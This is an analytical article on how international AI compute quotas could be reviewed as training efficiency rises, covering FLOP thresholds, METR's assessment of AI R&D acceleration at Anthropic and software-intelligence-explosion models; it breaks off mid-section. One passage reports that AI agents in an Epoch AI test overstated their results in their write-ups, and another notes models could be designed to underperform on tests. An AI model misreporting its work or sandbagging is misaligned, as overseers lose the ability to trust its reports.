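# Reviewing AI compute quotas when AI speeds up algorithmic research

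## What a compute quota limits and why better algorithms loosen it

A compute quota limits the amount of computation that a state or firm may use to train artificial intelligence. Such quotas are proposed by people who want to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Developers make those systems by running a learning algorithm over very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Since about 2010, systems trained with more computation have mostly been more capable, so a limit on computation is roughly a limit on capability. But capability also depends on the algorithms and the data, and researchers keep improving both, so a quota that nobody revises permits more capable systems every year.

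No international compute quota is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical enforcement methods, describes the international proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea because, he said, America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Anyone drafting a review clause today has to work from draft treaties and from laws that use computation for less restrictive purposes.

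### Counting computation

A compute quota limits the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep about 5,300 of these chips busy for a week at full speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run that size at around a million dollars.

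There is less agreement on which computation to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a broad mass of data and then post-train it, for example to follow instructions or solve problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training, or also post-training and the computation a model uses once it is in service. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. When they wrote, post-training usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and many firms repeat it on the same model, so measuring it each time would be a burden. But they also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Leaving it out may be tolerable for a rule that only requires developers to file reports, but it would seriously weaken a quota,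 because developers would move their effort to whatever the quota didn't count.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) closes most of this gap. It comes from the same institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that training tunes, and sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

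A compute cap is a limit on training computation, and it can take two forms. A per-run cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. An overall cap limits how much computation all parties together may use for training in a given period, such as a year. A compute quota is one party's share of an overall cap.

Existing drafts mostly cap individual training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and name no level. The other four would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the lowest threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the next-lowest and calls for a "pause button" built on controls in the chips themselves. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and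 colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the highest.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest. This is partly because, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes, nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous system.

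Governments have used similar compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to ban training runs for their size. The European Union's AI Act imposes notification, testing and security duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold's purpose can determine whether it should rise or fall over time. A quota meant to hold capability down has to fall as algorithms improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for extra scrutiny that should rise over time, so that it continues to cover only a handful of frontier systems.

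### Why the limit falls on computation

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly. They settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do until its developer has trained it, and by then a dangerous system may already exist. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data, and already does so to budget for it. Inspectors can track the count during the run. Heim and Koessler point out that the company renting out the chips can also confirm it without seeing the developer's code or data.

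Capability tests have further weaknesses even after training. A test can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Developers can pick the tests that suit them or design a model to do badly. A treaty that depended on such results would invite a dispute over every model near the threshold.

A quota could instead limit effective compute, which is the FLOP of a training run multiplied by training efficiency (capability obtained per FLOP) relative to a base date. If methods have become three times as efficient since the base date, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴. This limit would allow fewer FLOP as methods improved, without any review. Heim and Koessler nevertheless advise regulators against it for now. Calculating effective compute requires measuring the finished model's performance, the result depends on the test used, and checking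 it may require access to the developer's trade secrets. The parties care about effective compute but can police only FLOP, so a review clause lets them adjust the FLOP limit as training efficiency changes.

A newer candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training and is also expressed as perplexity. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on it. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who considers loss a much better measure than computation alone for this reason.

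But loss doesn't measure what post-training adds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares models with public parameters and equal perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a perplexity limit loosens too, at roughly half the speed at which the best models improve. It also shares the basic defect of capability tests, since nobody can measure a model's loss before training begins. FLOP remains the better unit for the quota itself, and loss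 looks more useful as evidence when the parties revise it.

### How a fixed quota loosens

If a party has a quota of 10²⁴ FLOP and training efficiency triples each year, then after one year the party can train, within its quota, a system that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After three years it can train one that would have taken 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column of the table gives the quota that would have kept effective compute at its starting level.

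| Years since the start | Effective compute under a fixed quota of 10²⁴ FLOP | Quota that holds effective compute at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues class as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would exclude such a model at first but allow an equally capable one a year later. At the same pace, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, equal to the gap between the strictest and most lenient proposed limits, would take a little over six years. By then, a treaty that started with the lowest limit and never revised it would permit models as capable as those the highest limit would have permitted at the outset.

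The threefold rate is a historical average, and MIRI suspects that the recent trend is much faster. The gains also arrive unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language systems, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Drift is the factor by which training efficiency has risen since the data cut-off for the current quota. In the example it is 3 after one year and 27 after three. Parties cannot hold it at exactly 1, so they have to agree on a tolerated drift, the largest they will accept before the quota must change. Whether they stay within it depends on the review interval, which is the time between scheduled reviews, and the revision lag, which runs from a review's data cut-off to the day the revised quota binds. If the cut-off is 1 January and the new quota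 binds on 1 July, drift is already about 1.7 on that day. The first quota also has a lag. MIRI imagines its agreement entering into force one to two years after the draft, so at threefold a year drift would reach between 3 and 9 before the treaty binds anyone. This is one reason MIRI proposed a limit below the training computation of existing models.

A gain in efficiency does not always call for an equal cut in the quota. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper bound on how fast a threshold needs to fall. It could fall more slowly if societies learned to defend themselves against a given capability, or if researchers found that models of a certain size were less dangerous than they had feared. The parties should weigh the evidence for a slower reduction in a review, because a fixed quota loosens as algorithms improve, whether or not the evidence supports loosening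 it.

Research automation, the use of AI systems to do some or all of AI research, could make the drift much faster. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train models with fewer operations. Its developer uses the method to train a better system within the same quota. That system is also better at research, so it finds the next saving sooner. The developer never needs a larger quota, although the experiments that test each idea do use computation, and a shortage of it may slow the process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as already starting to automate more of the process of building themselves. Scher and colleagues fear that AI able to do much of this work could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware, so their draft restricts the research as well as the computation.

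If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms became three times as efficient every six months instead of every year, efficiency would grow 729-fold in three years rather than 27-fold.

### What a review can change

A review of a quota system can change the overall cap or the parties' shares, and these changes raise different problems. Under an overall cap of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, countries A and B might each hold 40% and everyone else 20%. After a drift of 3, the parties can restore the original effective compute by cutting the cap to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The quotas of A and B would each fall from 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but their shares would stay at 40%. Raising A's share to 45% would leave the cap unchanged but take five percentage points from other parties.

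Drift is mainly a reason to change the overall level of the quotas rather than each party's share, because good methods tend to spread, though not always quickly. If A keeps its best algorithms secret and its efficiency has risen sixfold while B's has risen threefold, equal quotas give A twice as much effective compute as B, and B has a fair case for a larger share. But if the parties must settle that claim before they can change the level, the quotas will keep loosening in the meantime. It seems wiser to fix shares as percentages and adjust the level separately. The MIRI draft avoids the difficulty by setting the same per-run cap for every party, but it leaves total compute unlimited.

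Because better algorithms loosen a quota, its level must be revised, which raises the questions of how often, by whom and on what evidence. Opinions already differ widely on how often. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any global standard to need revisiting "within a year or two". Heim and Koessler, writing about the US reporting threshold, wanted a check at least every couple of months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed quota loosens by a factor of 9 in two years and 1.2 in two months.

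Most schemes need a quota body, an international technical body that measures progress and proposes or makes changes to the quota. In the MIRI draft, such a body proposes new thresholds, which the United States and China can each veto. Its head may change a threshold immediately for thirty days if delay would endanger security. The evidence may be the hardest part to get, because the companies whose training the quota would limit have the best measurements of training efficiency.

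## Measuring how fast training efficiency rises and how much AI contributes

A quota body has to infer training efficiency by comparing models from different dates, using each model's capability score and the number of FLOP used to train it. Most leading developers keep their FLOP counts secret, so outside researchers have to estimate them. Under a quota, the parties would have to report these counts, so obtaining the capability scores would be the harder task.

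### How to estimate a yearly gain

Comparing old and new models first requires a common scale. A single test rarely provides one, because the best models now answer nearly every question on the tests of a few years ago, while the models of those years would fail nearly every question on today's hardest tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It uses item response theory, a technique from exam marking, to estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, based on which models did well on which tests. The index can place two models on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as the results of other models connect the tests.

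*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by Ho and colleagues behind the index, describes two ways of estimating efficiency from such scores. The first is to hold capability fixed. Analysts take a model that was among the best of its day, look for later models that reached about the same score with fewer FLOP, and fit a line through the falling counts if they find at least three. As an idealized example, suppose a leading model of early 2023 took 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and models with the same score took 9 × 10²⁴ in early 2024, 3 × 10²⁴ in 2025 and 1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Efficiency would then have tripled each year.

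Analysts can instead hold FLOP fixed and measure how much scores rise among models that used about the same amount. To convert that rise into an efficiency gain, they also need to know how much extra computation raises scores. If ten times the FLOP adds 10 points, and scores at a fixed level of FLOP rise by 5 points a year, then a year of better methods raises scores as much as multiplying FLOP by about 3.2 (the square root of ten).

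Comparing just two models can give a badly misleading picture of how fast training efficiency is rising. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Most of that difference must come from how the two companies chose to spend their computation, because a fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year. A review clause that let a party prove drift from one pair of models would be easy to abuse, so the clause should require a trend across several pairs.

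### Repeating an old result and advancing the frontier

When analysts hold capability fixed, they measure how much compute developers need to repeat an old result. That amount can fall faster than the frontier advances. Developers repeating a result already know that it is possible and can train on the output of the model that achieved it first, while developers at the frontier have no better model to copy.

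Which of these rates matters more depends on how high the limit is. If a quota permits runs as large as today's largest, the parties mainly need to know how much more capable the best models become at a given number of FLOP. The lowest proposed per-run cap, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 10²⁴ FLOP, is below what existing models took to train. The risk under such a cap is that someone reproduces an existing model within the limit, and how soon that happens depends on how fast the compute needed to do so falls. Stopping frontier research would not immediately stop this kind of gain, because developers could still learn from today's models. A quota body should therefore publish both rates, so that the parties can set the quota using the rate that matters at its level.

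### The threefold rate and its limits

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models going back to 2012. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which most people round to 3. Progress in other fields was slower. In image classification, the computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Across image classification, game-playing and language together, the report puts the gain at tenfold every two to five years, or between 1.6-fold and 3.2-fold a year.

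The estimated gain also depends on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' estimate compounds to a factor of 22,000 over ten years. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain over a decade could be as small as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, would have given a 32-fold gain over the same period.

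The paper attributes the gap to two changes that save more as training runs get larger. At the training scales of 2023, 72% of the gain it measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

A quota body that tracked efficiency with small experiments would therefore understate the gain in large runs, so it should measure in runs about as large as the quota permits. A deep cut in the quota might slow the rise in efficiency a little, since some methods save less in smaller runs. The concentration of gains in a few discoveries is a bigger problem for a review clause. If two discoveries account for most of a decade's progress, the average rate is a poor guide to any particular year, and a third discovery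 of that size could bring several years' worth of expected gains at once.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also accounts for hardware price-performance, which improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Cheaper chips make evasion cheaper, though they don't loosen a quota, which counts FLOPs regardless of their price. Together, cheaper hardware and more efficient training cut the cost of training a model of a given capability almost fourfold a year, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller collections of chips.

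The threefold rate also leaves out much of what developers now do after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* describes rapidly growing work on fine-tuning, access to software tools and better use of computation when a model is in use. Better fine-tuning counts as training efficiency in a quota system. Gains made when a model is in use strictly don't count, but they also let a party get more capability from the same quota. The threefold rate is therefore better read as a floor than as a central estimate.

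### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The historical estimates cover a period when people did nearly all of the research. The most detailed evidence on what has changed since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR staff access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

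METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

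Outsiders can't easily reproduce the calculation. According to the reference page *epoch ai*, Anthropic's version drew on around 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's aren't directly comparable.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do, in which case its own scores are the better guide and including other companies' models distorts the estimate. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so a quota body should use both numbers.

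Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models don't fit that account. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. A quota body that could test only public models would have noticed the change late or missed it, so the agreement should also give it the scores of unreleased models and the date each finished training.

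AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of it, perhaps 80%. If that is a share of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI lifted the pace by about 0.7 and everything else by about 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. The cause hardly matters for setting the next quota, because drift loosens a quota whatever produced it. It does matter for forecasting, since a gain from hiring more people may level off, while a gain from AI could grow as the systems improve.

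Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The concern about rivals is reasonable, and publishing efficient methods would itself speed up the drift. But a government that had to accept a smaller quota because of such a redacted assessment could not check the reasoning and would have to trust the assessors. That is a lot to expect of China if the assessors are American, or of the United States if they are Chinese.

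Even so, METR had better access than any other outside group whose findings are public, and the main finding holds in some form under most of the alternative analyses. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that training efficiency will keep rising at its old rate, but not to support a single precise estimate of the new rate.

### From capability growth to efficiency growth

Doubling the historical rate of efficiency gains to match METR's figure of two would give too low a rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), which treats capability as effective compute, the product of training FLOP and efficiency. If FLOP keep growing at their old pace and the product grows twice as fast, efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth, so its growth rate must more than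 double.

Suppose FLOP and efficiency each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. If capability now advances twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. FLOP still only triple, so efficiency must rise 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, efficiency now rises as much in one year as it used to in three, while capability rises as much as it used to in two.

In general, let *s* be the acceleration of capability growth, and let *r* be the old growth of FLOP divided by the old growth of efficiency, both measured in logarithms. Then:

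acceleration of efficiency growth = *s* + *r*(*s* − 1)

In the example, *s* is 2 and *r* is 1, so the answer is 3. If FLOP used to contribute a third of the growth in effective compute instead of half, *r* is 0.5 and the answer is 2.5. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody is sure how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.

The table applies the formula to METR's figures, with *r* between 0.5 and 1. The last column assumes that efficiency used to rise threefold a year.

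| Capability growth compared with the earlier pace | Efficiency growth compared with the earlier pace | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 1 | 3-fold |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 6- to 7-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.8 to 2 | 7- to 9-fold |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 13- to 22-fold |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 | about 60- to 160-fold |

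Small disagreements about capability lead to large ones about efficiency. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 amounts to the difference between a gain of about 6-fold a year and one of about 20-fold.

The conversion assumes that each additional point on the index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute across the whole scale. If points are easier to earn on newer tests, the table overstates the gain. It would also overstate training efficiency if models scored higher because they spent more computation on each answer. On the other hand, the threefold starting rate comes from an earlier period than METR's baseline, and if efficiency was already rising faster by 2024, every row should be higher. The bottom row combines the extremes of several uncertain numbers, so it is not a sound basis for setting a quota.

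Cotra extends the analysis from efficiency to researchers' productivity. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so discovery speeds up by less than their productivity does. If labour and experiments matter equally, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. She puts today's figure at perhaps 10 times, because the easy discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

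Other estimates of researchers' productivity are lower. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real speed-up of labour at about 1.55 times, and calculated that even a fourfold speed-up would make overall progress only 1.75 times as fast. In July, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the quality of the code had not changed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

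Rapid improvement over the year may explain part of the spread between 1.55 and 12, but these figures are also guesses about something hard to observe, which makes them a poor basis for a quota. On Cotra's simple assumptions, making researchers ten times as productive would roughly triple the pace of discovery, and would raise it by less once the easy discoveries are gone. If a company reports a tenfold productivity gain from AI, a quota body should therefore not conclude that efficiency is growing ten times as fast.

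### Evidence from Google and Epoch AI

By contrast, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Google issued in October for one of its leading models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model. AI can make one stage much faster but barely speed up the whole process if the other stages take as long as before.

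This is in tension with METR's result. METR started from how fast scores rose and then estimated how much of the rise AI explained, while Google judged whether AI had sped up the research as a whole. The difference could come partly from these approaches and partly from the companies, since Anthropic may get more out of its systems. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit with Anthropic getting more. Neither source is neutral, because Google assessed itself and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. The safest reading for a quota body is that the pace now varies between companies, perhaps by a lot.

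A company could also report how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish research tasks without help. Doubling that share would not double the pace of research. Suppose research consisted entirely of such tasks, handing one over took no time and people did whatever the agents failed to do. If the agents' share rose from 25% to 50%, the share left to people would fall from 75% to 50%. Research would go from 1.3 times as fast as without agents to twice as fast, so the pace would rise by half. The true effect could be smaller, because research includes longer tasks and somebody has to check the results, or larger, because agents take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and they will favour those at which agents tend to succeed. A quota body could use the share as a sign that research is changing, but not to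 calculate drift.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can produce a new idea. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the technique, and the models being tested had never seen it. The agents had to find a method that improved training as much. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, so a quota body that accepts AI-written accounts could overestimate progress.

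This result is weaker evidence against METR's than it appears. Epoch AI compared the agents with a single human invention that was good enough to publish, but most gains in efficiency don't require an AI system to invent a method alone. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If people have the ideas and agents test them several times as fast, efficiency can rise much faster even though the agents would fail Epoch AI's test. The test is better evidence of how close AI is to doing research without people, which matters for how far the acceleration could go.

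| Source | What it measured | Finding | In conflict with METR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Growth of capability scores at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace | |
| *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* | Acceleration of the whole research process at Google | None that is significant | Yes, unless the companies differ |
| Owen and Bye | Ability to invent a training method | 15% of a human method's gain | No |

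### The rates a quota body should plan for

On this evidence, a quota body should plan for training efficiency to rise between 3-fold and 27-fold a year, with 9-fold as its working assumption. A 3-fold rise continues the historical trend, and would be right if Google's experience turned out to be typical. A 9-fold rise is twice the historical pace (two years of progress in one), somewhat above what METR's figure for all developers implies and somewhat below what its figure for Anthropic implies. A 27-fold rise is three times the historical pace, the top of Cotra's range.

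| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the FLOP needed to halve | FLOP after one year for what took 10²⁴ at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 27-fold | 2.5 months | 3.7 × 10²² |

The working assumption that training efficiency rises 9-fold a year is a judgment, and parties could reasonably pick a number closer to 6 or 15. They have less reason to pick 3, because underestimating the rise is harder to correct than overestimating it. If the body assumes 9-fold and the true rise is 3-fold, it cuts the quota too far, but the parties can restore the difference at the next review. If it assumes 3-fold and the true rise is 9-fold, the quota permits three times the intended effective compute after one year, and a later cut can't undo what developers learned from training in the meantime.

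The body should also plan around the developer with the best methods instead of the average one, because that developer will be the first to train a more capable system within its quota. The public evidence for a fast pace comes from one company over one year, when no quota restricted anyone's experiments. A binding quota might slow the research and so lower the rate, but the body would be unwise to count on a slowdown when it sets the first quotas, until it has measurements from a period when quotas were binding.

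## How far automation could speed up research under a compute cap

A forecast of 9-fold growth a year assumes that training efficiency keeps rising at a constant rate. Automation could make that rate increase, because better AI systems may also be better at finding the next improvement. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how far this acceleration could go without additional chips. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for continuing acceleration from better software alone, where software means everything that improves AI except more computation, including algorithms and data. Most of their models hold computation constant, so the models are a fair first approximation to research under an overall cap.

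### The feedback model

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AI systems can do every task in AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who find further improvements. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the work needed for each improvement, and otherwise slows down.

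Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, then four after the next doubling. How much research speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if progress fades | Months taken | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Months taken |
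|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the work needed triples with each doubling, it grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Software can't become infinitely good in eight months, so at some point it would have to approach a physical limit and the pattern would break down.

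The parameter *r*, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative work on it doubles. In the simple model it fixes how each doubling time compares with the last:

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the ratio is 1 and growth is steady. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

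Eth and Davidson also consider cases where the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With *r* at 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even in the first case, where progress slows, software improves about 30-fold in under a year. That figure is for how much research the AI systems can do on the same chips, which probably doubles about twice for each doubling of training efficiency. Training efficiency would therefore rise by a factor of five or six, and a quota would loosen by the same factor. Eth and Davidson therefore warn anyone planning a pause that halting hardware growth at that point could still leave a year of improvement at roughly today's overall pace.

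### What *r* might be

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the rate at which software improves by the growth rate of the effort put into it. Epoch AI has done this for several fields, usually measuring effort by the number of people who published papers. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition has the best data, and even there the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

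*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it step by step for automated research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields abler models | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
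| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. A modest error in any of them would move *r* across the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson, somewhat reluctantly, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under constant hardware at 30% to 60%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the same estimates, also finds a range that spans 1 and attributes this uncertainty to poor measures of both research effort and its results.

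Davidson and Houlden then simulate what follows full automation, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on *r*. The table gives the chance that several years of overall AI progress, measured at the recent pace, would happen in a much shorter time.

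| Years of overall progress | Chance of fitting them into one year | Chance of fitting them into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Overall progress normally includes growth in computing power, but in the simulation all the progress has to come from software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that three years of overall progress equal a thousandfold rise in effective compute. If software delivered that much progress in one year, a fixed quota would allow a thousand times as much effective compute by the end of that year.

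Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers, but it is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The simulation accounts for many researchers working at once and duplicating some of each other's work, so differences in *r* have a weaker effect than in the simple formula. With the central values, including an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. If the pace jumped eightfold and stayed there for a year, it would bring eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress. Between two reviews, the size of that jump may matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

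### Whether a shortage of computation would stop the acceleration

The main objection to these models is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose every idea needs a test that takes 10²⁰ FLOP and a developer has 10²³ FLOP a year for research. The developer can test 1,000 ideas a year, whether it employs a thousand researchers or a million. Labour and computation are then complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. But if better researchers can discard weak ideas before testing them, or learn as much from smaller tests, extra labour makes up for a shortage of computation, and the two are substitutes.

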